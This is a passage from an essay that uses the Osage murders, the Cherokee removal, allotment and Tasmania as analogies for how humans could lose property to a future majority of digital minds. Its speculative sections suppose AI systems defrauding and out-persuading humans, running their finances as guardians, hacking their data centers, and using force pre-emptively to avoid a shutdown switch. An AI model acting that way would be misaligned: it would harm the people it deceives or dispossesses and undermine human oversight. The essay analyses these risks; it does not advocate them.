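Congress had made headrights hard to buy, but a white person could inherit one, so outsiders had a motive to marry Osage people and then kill them. William Hale, a rich rancher, persuaded his nephew Ernest Burkhart to marry an Osage woman named Mollie Kyle. In 1921 a gunman shot her sister Anna, and their mother died two months later. In 1923 a bomb killed another sister, Rita, and Rita's husband. Mollie inherited her relatives' headrights as they died, and investigators found that someone was poisoning her too. If she had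 died, Burkhart could have inherited from her. Hale also arranged the murder of her cousin Henry Roan after making himself the beneficiary of Roan's $25,000 life insurance.

The coroner's office covered up killings with false death certificates, and the police did not investigate most of the killings. George Bigheart, the chief's son, died of suspected poisoning in 1923, soon after a court made Hale his guardian. A lawyer who had gone to the hospital to hear what Bigheart knew disappeared from his train home, and searchers later found his body beside the railway. Estimates of the number of murders range from about two dozen to several hundred.

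Legal control, fraud and killing made one another easier. Guardians knew how much money their wards had and who would inherit it, and a ward who did not control his own money had trouble hiring a lawyer or moving away. Fraud produced the wills, debts and insurance policies that gave someone a claim when the victim died. Murder let the claimants collect and removed witnesses. Officials who had taken bribes had reason to protect the next guardian.

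Federal agents eventually broke the conspiracy, and juries convicted Hale and several accomplices. The Osage were about 0.1% of Oklahoma's population, the same share as humans in the earlier example of 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds. But the Osage could ask Washington for help when the local courts failed them, while humans under a worldwide digital majority would have no outside government to ask.

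### The reform of 1925

In 1925, the U.S. Congress barred courts from appointing a guardian for most Osage without written approval from the Secretary of the Interior. Existing guardians had 30 days to give a full account under oath and return whatever they had received above $4,000 a year for each adult. From then on, both the court and a federal official had to approve guardians' spending. The act also stopped convicted killers from inheriting from their victims, and it allowed only people of Indian ancestry to inherit from Osage who were at least half Indian.

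The new rules had large gaps. The ban on killers inheriting applied only after a conviction, and few of the murders led to one. The ancestry rule exempted people who were already married to Osage, so it would not have stopped Burkhart. According to Osage Culture, the Secretary of the Interior kept letting non-Osage people inherit headrights until 1978. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Non-Osage Headright Holders* (2022) lists the University of Texas, the Archbishop of New York and an oil company among the owners. A headright paid $6,230 in September 2026, according to the Osage Nation's *HPP History/Production Information*. The journalist Felix Clary reports that some non-Osage owners have asked to return their headrights, but that legislation in effect since 1984 makes this difficult.

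The government also lost money it invested for the Osage. The House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Tribal and Individual Affairs of the Osage Indians of Oklahoma* (1938) mentions losses on mortgages and on shares in building and loan associations. Yet the Osage council asked Congress to extend federal trusteeship until 1984 and to limit what the trustee could buy. The Osage seem to have preferred a flawed trustee whose rules they could negotiate to no trustee.

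### AI against expert persuaders

Swindlers in Osage County had to win their victims' trust in person, but an AI can talk to millions of people at once, and in text it already persuades people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes.

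The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants' views relative to a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
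| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, averaged eight hours of paid research before the experiment. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores rose by about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI's advantage came mainly from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

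In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

These were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and a £1 bonus is much easier to give away than a house. AI's effect on their policy views had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed them again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

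Someone who signed away his house would not recover it when his opinion changed back. The law could protect him by letting humans cancel any large gift or sale within a year. But a digital buyer running at 1,000 times human speed would have to wait 1,000 subjective years to be sure of its purchase, and might refuse to deal with humans on those terms.

### Fraud for five cents

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $4.9 billion to online crime in 2024, 43% more than in 2023, according to the FBI. The average loss was $83,000. Most victims never report fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission estimated that older Americans' total fraud losses that year were between $10 billion and $80 billion.

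The need for human labour has limited fraud, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could remove this limit. Suppose a scam takes a 14-minute conversation and brings in $83,000 when it works. A human swindler paid $10 an hour costs $2.33 per attempt, so the scam is profitable if more than one attempt in 36,000 succeeds. At 20 cents an hour, a digital mind costs about 5 cents per attempt, so it needs only one success in 1.7 million and could afford to try almost everyone repeatedly.

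Digital minds would be victims of fraud too, so a digital majority would want laws against it. It might enforce them unevenly, as Osage County did. If a trick worked only on humans, the police might blame human gullibility, and tolerating the fraud would set a precedent that posed little danger to digital minds, even if humans lost a great deal.

### A digital standard of competence

The majority could also respond to fraud by taking decisions away from humans for their own protection. In English law, a person lacks the capacity to make a decision if an impairment of their mind stops them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it, weighing it or communicating their choice. Being less clever than one's neighbours doesn't count as an impairment. A digital legislature could drop the requirement of impairment. Then, if ordinary contracts ran to a million pages, every unaided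 human would fail the test.

The Oklahoma courts were wrong to treat the Osage as less able than their white neighbours to manage money. A digital court that found humans worse than digital minds at managing money might be right, which would make its decision harder to fight.

The guardian might also mean well. It could earn 8% on a human's savings where he would have earned 5%, and stop him from giving his house to a charming stranger. But it might decide he would be happier in a small flat with excellent virtual reality, sell his farm to a data center at full price and spend the money on him. Because he would get the farm's full value, this would not be expropriation, but he would still lose the farm against his will. If he complained, the guardian could treat the complaint as more evidence of bad judgement, much as the Oklahoma court treated the woman's savings.

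Fees alone could make guardianship costly. An annual fee of 2% of the estate would take as much as the 2% wealth tax in the earlier example, which took 40% of the owner's income. These fees would give professional guardians a reason to lobby for putting more humans under their control.

Some digital minds would have reason to object to a standard based on the average mind. Any mind that fell behind newer models could fail it, and a large share would be below average from the start. Legislators who wanted their votes would probably set the standard low enough for nearly every digital mind to pass, which might leave humans as the only large group below it.

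### Support in place of control

Disability law offers humans a good alternative to guardianship. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity, the power to hold rights and make binding decisions, on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to provide access to the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty told governments to replace substituted decision-making, in which a guardian decides for someone, with supported decision-making, in which the person decides with help. A 2015 Texas law along these lines lets an adult with a disability choose a supporter who can explain the options and communicate the adult's decisions but can't make them.

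If this applied to humans in a digital society, a court would judge a human together with his advisers. Needing an accountant to do her taxes doesn't make a chief executive incompetent, and a human who used a digital assistant to explain a million-page contract could also make a reasonable decision about it. Under English law, an unwise decision isn't by itself evidence of incapacity, so by the same rule a human could keep a garden that would earn far more as a server farm.

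Critics of the committee think it goes too far, because someone in a coma can't make a decision no matter how much help he gets. Canada and Australia ratified the treaty on the understanding that it allows substituted decisions in some cases. That exception would be dangerous for humans if digital judges saw human reasoning as close to a coma.

Support can also turn into control. If an adviser is far more persuasive than the person it advises, that person may agree with whatever it recommends. The convention requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, with regular review by an independent body, but under a digital majority the reviewers would probably be digital minds too.

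### Guardian AIs

Bostrom and Shulman propose limiting human exposure to extremely persuasive AIs. People might have to use special interfaces or "guardian AIs" to deal with them, and personal assistants could help people evaluate other AIs' arguments. These guardians would filter and advise, but would not necessarily manage anyone's property.

An interface could slow a persuader down. In the experiments, slowing AI down made it only as persuasive as the coached debaters, who still moved people's views by almost ten points. A guardian could also check facts, which the participants could not do. Suppose a human gets ten fraudulent approaches a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling him. He has about a 31% chance of falling for at least one each year. If a guardian blocks 99% of them, the risk falls to about 0.4% a year, but it still adds up to 17% over 50 years.

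But whoever controls the guardian controls what the human hears. A company or legislature could change the guardian's behaviour with a software update, and the human might never notice. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that firms that build persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to it.

Bostrom and Shulman admit that humans would struggle to verify that an AI is honest, especially one capable of strategic thinking. They suggest a chain of trust, in which each person relies on some authority able to check a particular AI. If AIs checked by different authorities agreed, people could accept their answer. People would need to set this up while human experts could still inspect the systems, because later they might have to rely on digital inspectors.

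The Osage case suggests rules for guardians. A guardian should earn a fixed fee and never lend to its ward, buy from him or inherit from him. A guardian would be safer if it could only warn the ward about a deal and delay it, leaving the decision to him. He should also be able to dismiss the guardian, although a swindler would then start by persuading him to do so. If dismissal took effect only after several months, much of the swindler's influence might wear off first.

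### Records nobody can check

A human could lose property without deciding anything if he could no longer prove that it was his. Shares and bank balances are entries in someone else's database, and an owner usually proves his claim with documents, passwords, his face or his voice. AI can already imitate faces and voices, so a thief could use it to pose as either the owner or the bank. If forgers could make 99 false deeds to a house that looked as genuine as the real one, a court could no longer tell from the deeds who owned it.

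The court would have to use other evidence, such as who lived in the house. That would help a homeowner more than a landlord, and it wouldn't help a shareholder, who has only the record. Even someone living in the house might need a judge who counted ordinary human use of it as possession, as in disputes with squatters.

Digital minds would also need reliable records, probably more than humans would, since most of their wealth might exist only as data. They would have good reason to prevent a general collapse of record-keeping. The more likely danger is that records would stay accurate only for those able to check them. Digital owners might secure their property with cryptographic keys and constant automatic audits, while humans relied on a guardian to tell them what they owned.

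Owners can lose income this way for decades. In 2000 the Osage Nation sued the United States, alleging that it had mismanaged their oil assets and failed to pay royalties. The government settled in 2011 for $380 million. The Osage had elected leaders, lawyers and a court that would hear the case. A human who suspected a digital company of underpaying his dividends would need all of those, as well as someone able to understand the company's accounts.

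Humans could reduce the risk by keeping copies of ownership records with several independent institutions, including paper copies that only humans could change. England's land registry compensates innocent owners who lose out when it registers a forged transfer. But compensation depends on a government willing to pay, and paper records help only if the police will evict someone who holds a forged deed.

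## Taking by force and taking by law: the Cherokee removal and the allotment of Indian land

The Cherokee had strong proof that they owned their land. The United States had signed more than a dozen treaties with them since 1785, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. In 1838 the army marched them off the land anyway, under a treaty their government had never signed. Half a century later, Congress began to take a much larger area from other tribes, and eventually from the Cherokee again, mostly through surveys, deeds and sales.

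### How the Cherokee lost their land

When the United States was weak, it usually bought Indian land, because buying was cheaper than fighting. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war to please a few intruders would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth. In 1802 Georgia gave up its claims to what became Alabama and Mississippi in return for a federal promise to end Indian land rights within Georgia. Federal officials expected the Cherokee to sell their land or gradually disappear.

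*Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases* (Crepelle, 2025) describes how the Cherokee prospered. They ran European-style farms, had three times the literacy rate of their white neighbours, and in 1827 adopted a constitution with three branches of government. This success made Georgia more hostile, because it showed that the Cherokee meant to stay. Georgia declared their laws void, claimed the gold mines on their land and barred Indians from testifying in cases that involved white people. A Cherokee farmer who saw a white man steal his cattle could not testify against him in a Georgia court. A digital court could do the same to humans by ruling that human memory is too unreliable to count as evidence.

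Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. Gray and Jenkins (2023) call it the main legislative achievement of President Andrew Jackson's first two years. The Act let him negotiate treaties that exchanged land in the east for land west of the Mississippi, and it paid for the move. It did not authorize him to force anyone to leave, and Jackson said removal "should be voluntary". But he also said Indians who stayed would have to obey the states, including Georgia.

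The Cherokee hired a former attorney general and went to the Supreme Court. In 1831 the Court dismissed their case, ruling that a tribe was not a foreign nation. Chief Justice John Marshall compared the tribe to a ward and the United States to its guardian, a relationship that later greatly harmed the Osage. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), two missionaries appealed after Georgia sentenced them to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws "can have no force" on Cherokee land. Georgia kept the missionaries in prison anyway, and Jackson called the decision "still born".

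In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee who thought the land was already lost signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land in the west. The eastern land covered roughly 7 million acres, so the cash payment came to about 70 cents an acre, when the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25. John Ross, the elected chief, sent Congress a protest with 15,665 names on it, from a nation of about 16,000. The Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In May 1838, 7,000 soldiers began rounding up Cherokee families into stockades. About a quarter of the nation, some 4,000 people, died in the camps or on the journey to what is now Oklahoma.

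### Was removal irrational?

Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even from the Americans' point of view. Other tribes saw that the United States had broken its promises to the Cherokee, so they had less reason to negotiate, which made the Indian Wars worse. If he is right, a digital majority that thought carefully would not treat humans as Jackson treated the Cherokee.

The most expensive war of the period seems to support him, but the Seminole who fought it can't have learned their distrust from what happened to the Cherokee under the Treaty of New Echota. Their first major attack came on 28 December 1835, the day before that treaty was signed. They were fighting over their own disputed treaty. The government claimed they had agreed to move west from Florida, and they denied it. The war lasted until 1842 and cost about $30 million, roughly a year's federal budget, and some of the Seminole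 never left.

According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties with tribes far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and then battles outnumbered treaties for three decades. Assadi's theory predicts this pattern, but the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney attribute it to the standing army that the United States built up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, settlers who wanted to take a tribe's land by force usually had to do the fighting themselves. Afterwards soldiers did the fighting and taxpayers paid for it, so settlers had less reason to prefer a deal.

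Tribes also kept signing treaties. The United States ratified about 368 between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*, and more than half of them came after the Removal Act. In 1851, more than 100 nations in California signed treaties in which they gave up 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The Senate rejected and hid the treaties, and the nations lost the land without payment. They may have bargained, two decades after removal began, because their other choices were worse.

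In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, Spirling (2012) tested statistically what determined the terms of the treaties. He converted almost 600 treaties into computer-readable text, measured how similar their wording was, and used that to place each one on a scale from mild to harsh in the land and resources it took. A rule that ended formal treaty-making in 1871, and gave the House of Representatives more say, made little difference. His 2014 summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, explains that terms worsened in the 1820s because the United States was getting stronger and the tribes weaker. This was before the Removal Act, so removal looks more like a result of the shift in power than the start of the harsher treatment.

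Military force also lowered land prices when it wasn't used. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. Even a tribe that completely distrusted the government could agree to sell if refusing would bring the army. By the twentieth century, the government had paid a total of some $800 million, according to the Independent Institute. Spread over the 1.9 billion acres of the 48 contiguous states, that is about 42 cents an acre.

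Assadi may still be right that the country as a whole lost money. Removal in the 1830s opened about 25 million acres to white settlers, worth $31 million at the minimum price of $1.25 an acre. The Seminole war alone would have used up that sum. But planters and speculators could make far more than the minimum price from good cotton land, and Georgia wanted the land for its railways, voters and slaveholders. Taxpayers in Massachusetts helped pay for the war. The cost of breaking promises deters a government only if the people who gain from breaking them also bear that cost.

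The motives for removal are also hard to settle. Assadi blames Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land, while Prucha, in *Andrew Jackson's Indian Policy*, objects to the "devil theory" that Jackson was simply an Indian-hater. If the inability to control settlers mattered most, the precedent is worse for humans, because a digital majority might sincerely want to respect humans' property deeds and still fail to control members who ignored them.

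Assadi prefers Jefferson's policy to removal. Jefferson thought tribes that gave up hunting for modern farming might need only about a tenth of their land, so the United States could take the rest without harming them. Assadi told Filan that this would have meant a "semi-coerced sale", which he considers economically rational but not necessarily just. Even this more patient policy would have taken about nine-tenths of the land, and Congress eventually tried something like it.

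### Allotment, step by step

The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide a tribe's shared reservation into private farms. Many of its supporters thought they were helping, since a family might be safer owning its land than relying on a tribal treaty. But when Congress considered an earlier version in 1880, a minority of the House committee on Indian affairs said the bill's real aim was to open Indian land to settlers.

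Each head of a family received 160 acres, each single adult or orphan 80 acres, and each other child 40 acres. Married women got nothing until Congress changed the shares in 1891. If a family didn't choose a plot within four years, a federal agent chose one for them. The government then held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the family couldn't sell it and the county couldn't tax it.

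The government could buy the leftover land, called surplus land, and open it to settlers. It held the money for the tribe, but Congress decided how to spend it. At first the tribe had to agree to the sale. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Kiowa and neighbouring tribes objected that a treaty required three-quarters of their adult men to sign before they gave up any land. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty.

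The table shows an imaginary reservation of 600,000 acres under the original rules. Its 2,000 people are 400 married couples, 200 single adults and 1,000 children. The families later lose two-thirds of their plots, as allotted families did across the country.

| Stage | Acres still in Indian hands | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reservation | 600,000 | 100% |
| After division into farms and sale of the surplus | 120,000 | 20% |
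| After families lose two-thirds of their plots | 40,000 | 7% |

Families lost their plots in several ways. A law of 1902 let heirs sell inherited land. From 1906, officials could end the trust early for owners they judged "competent and capable", and they later gave full title to thousands of people who had not asked for it. Once an owner had full title, the county could tax the land and a bank could lend against it. Many owners had little cash, so they sold cheaply, defaulted on loans or lost the land for unpaid tax. Land that stayed in trust passed to heirs in undivided shares. If each owner had four children, a 160-acre farm would have 64 owners after three generations, each with a share equivalent to two and a half acres.

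Indian land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Surplus land accounted for about 60 million acres of the loss, and families' own plots for about 27 million. Nearly half of what remained was desert or close to it. The total fell less sharply than in the example because the government never divided some reservations.

Dividing the land also made it harder for the owners to resist. A tribe could refuse to sell a valley, or hire one lawyer for everyone. Once 500 families owned the valley separately, a buyer only had to find the ones who were short of money. Humans could face the same problem if they held their wealth in a common fund that nobody could sell. A digital legislature could offer each person their own share, along with the freedom to sell it, and many humans would welcome the offer. Over a few decades, cleverer and more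 patient buyers could acquire most of the shares, and a court could treat every sale as voluntary.

Congress extended allotment to the Cherokee and their neighbours in 1898, and the Cherokee Nation's 4.4 million acres in the west were divided into about 40,000 plots. An 1830 treaty had promised the Choctaw that no part of their new land would ever be in a state, but in 1907 that land became part of Oklahoma.

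### Tasmania

Assadi thinks writers on AI risk exaggerate how often conquerors take everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some princes in India kept their lands throughout British rule. But he told Filan that Spain kept the Aztec nobles because they made Mexico easier to run. A digital majority would not need humans to help it govern.

The closest case Assadi knows to a rational total expropriation is Tasmania, where the British settled in 1803. Within about thirty years, colonists had taken the island for farms and sheep, and fighting and disease had killed most of the Aboriginal people. The colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Thousands of descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today, although Assadi calls the Tasmanians "pretty much extinct".

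Assadi gives two reasons why Tasmania was so much worse than other conquests. Rising seas had cut the island off for about 12,000 years, and its small population had lost many technologies, so the gap in ability was extreme. The Tasmanians and the colonists also shared no property system, and the Tasmanians had no government the colonists could negotiate with.

The claim that nobody could negotiate seems too strong. The colonists could make a deal with the Tasmanians, but nothing forced them to keep it. The colony's agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent years travelling with Aboriginal guides and persuading bands to stop fighting. In January 1832, members of two of the groups that had resisted hardest walked into Hobart with him to meet the governor. In 1846, the exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country by agreement and were not prisoners.

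The gap between humans and digital minds could become far larger than the one in Tasmania, where both sides had the same kind of brain. Assadi accepts this, and relies on humans and AIs having shared a property system for a long time before the gap grows that large. The Cherokee case shows that such a system would need to be backed by votes and enforcement. The Cherokee had treaties, lawyers, a written constitution and a victory in the Supreme Court, and they still lost because they could neither vote in Georgia nor make the president act. Humans would start in a stronger position as full citizens, but they might end up in the Cherokee's position if digital minds outvoted them and supplied all the judges and police.

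### Seizing machines intact

War usually destroys part of what the winner wants. Killing a country's workers ends their production, but an attacker who hacks into a data center can run his own software on the same machines. Bostrom and Shulman point out that this increases the incentive to attack. They were thinking mainly of attacks on digital populations, but humans might own data centers, robots and power stations that a hacker could take in the same way.

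Suppose humans own $10 trillion of such property. The figures in the table are invented, but they show why the method matters.

| Method | Property destroyed | Other costs to the taker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | $4tn | $5tn | $1tn |
| Cyberattack | $0.5tn | $0.5tn | $9tn |
| A law that pays a tenth of the value | None | $1tn | $9tn |

If humans could add $2 trillion to the cost of a war, the attacker would lose money. With the same added cost, a cyberattack would still gain the attacker $7 trillion. Humans might also be unable to tell who had attacked them, and so be unable to punish the attacker.

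A digital majority would have strong reasons to stop such attacks. Emptying a human's bank account doesn't threaten a digital mind's body, but a flaw that exposes a human's data center might also expose one where digital minds live. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers who broke in there could commit mass murder or alter their victims. Digital minds might therefore fear hackers more than a tax on human land, and police them harder. The danger would come mainly from a faction that thought it could avoid being caught, or from a government that hacked only humans' machines and convinced everyone else that theirs were safe.

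### Could humans still do damage?

The Seminole numbered perhaps 5,000 people, about 0.03% of the United States population, and fighting them cost the country roughly 2% of a year's national output. In the earlier example with 8 trillion digital minds, humans would be 0.1% of the population. If attacking them were equally costly relative to the economy, it would cost $20 trillion out of a yearly output of $1,000 trillion. That is only $2,500 per human, so it would not deter an attacker who expected to gain more than that from each one.

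Humans might do better than the Seminole, because computers are fragile and need constant power. Filan pointed out that the more valuable AIs' property is, the easier it is for humans to destroy some of it, though he added that AIs might be much better at security. A digital army could also use hunger or disease against humans without damaging its own hardware.

Humans' ability to do damage might protect them only for a while. Bostrom and Shulman think rivals may race to grow instead of attacking immediately, and that coercion becomes easy once one side dominates. American policy followed roughly this course. The United States bought land from strong tribes in the 1790s and drove out weaker ones in the 1830s, and its population more than tripled in between. Digital minds that doubled in number every month would match that growth in less than two months. A treaty that humans signed from a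 position of strength could therefore be out of date within months.

### Choosing between force and law

Supporters of removal saw the advantages of using legal forms. Wilson Lumpkin, a congressman from Georgia, told the House that the United States bought Indian land "in preference to the sword". He attributed this choice to "humanity and benevolence", though he thought white farmers had a natural right to the land anyway.

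Taking property through law reduces resistance. The Cherokee spent years on lawsuits and petitions when they might otherwise have spent them preparing for war, and most allotted families lost their land through transactions that gave them no single moment to fight back. Law also produces a title that other people will accept. Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery in 1832, but the federal government still wanted a treaty, even a fraudulent one, before it removed the Cherokee. A hacker who seized a human's factory would likewise need a court to recognize him as the owner before a cautious bank would accept the factory as collateral.

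The law can also lower the price that owners get for their land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that private buyers could not get valid title to land directly from a tribe, so tribes couldn't make buyers bid against each other. *The dark side of efficiency* (Kades, 2000), a study of the case, begins with Tocqueville's remark that Americans had dispossessed the Indians "tranquilly, legally, philanthropically". A digital legislature could similarly order humans to sell land only to the state, and say that it was protecting them from swindlers.

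Law also reassures people who might otherwise take the victims' side. The Removal Act would have failed if three congressmen had switched their votes, and the promise that tribes would exchange their land voluntarily may well have won more than three votes. British investors kept buying American canal and bank bonds during the removals, so taking Indian land by treaty doesn't seem to have made those investors fear for their own property.

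Digital minds are more likely to turn to force first if they can't use the law. An AI that can't vote, sue or own anything has no legal way to take a human's land, so it would have to rebel or steal to get it. This strengthens Assadi's case for giving AIs rights, which he bases partly on the massacres that followed slave revolts. But the same rights that make a revolt less tempting would let AIs buy human property, sue for it and eventually vote to take it. Humans who grant these rights would be accepting a greater risk to their wealth to reduce the risk to their lives.

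Digital minds might also use force before trying the law if they expected humans to use a weapon or a shutdown switch against them, because waiting for a court would give humans time to strike. A faction might attack because it could never win a vote, and a thief who had found a security flaw might act at once if they expected someone to repair it by the next morning. Impatience could also favor force. At a 5% discount rate, $10 trillion that arrives after a 25-year trust period is worth only about $3 trillion today, and fast digital minds might not be willing to wait at all.

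Removal killed about a quarter of the Cherokee. Poverty and tuberculosis also killed many Indians while allotment was taking nearly two-thirds of all Indian land, but the Indian population counted by the census rose from about 250,000 in 1890 to more than 330,000 in 1930. It grew partly because families without land could still earn something, or ask relatives and the government for help. A law that took the last income of humans who couldn't find work would also kill them, though more slowly than an army would.

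People who survive a legal taking can also go back to court. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued the government for mismanaging the money it held in trust for the owners of allotted land. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, including $1.9 billion to buy the tiny shares of land held by heirs and return them to tribes. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, because dividing the land into private plots did not end the nation's claim to the territory. Neither case gave back most of what the tribes had lost, and both depended on written records and living descendants who could use them.
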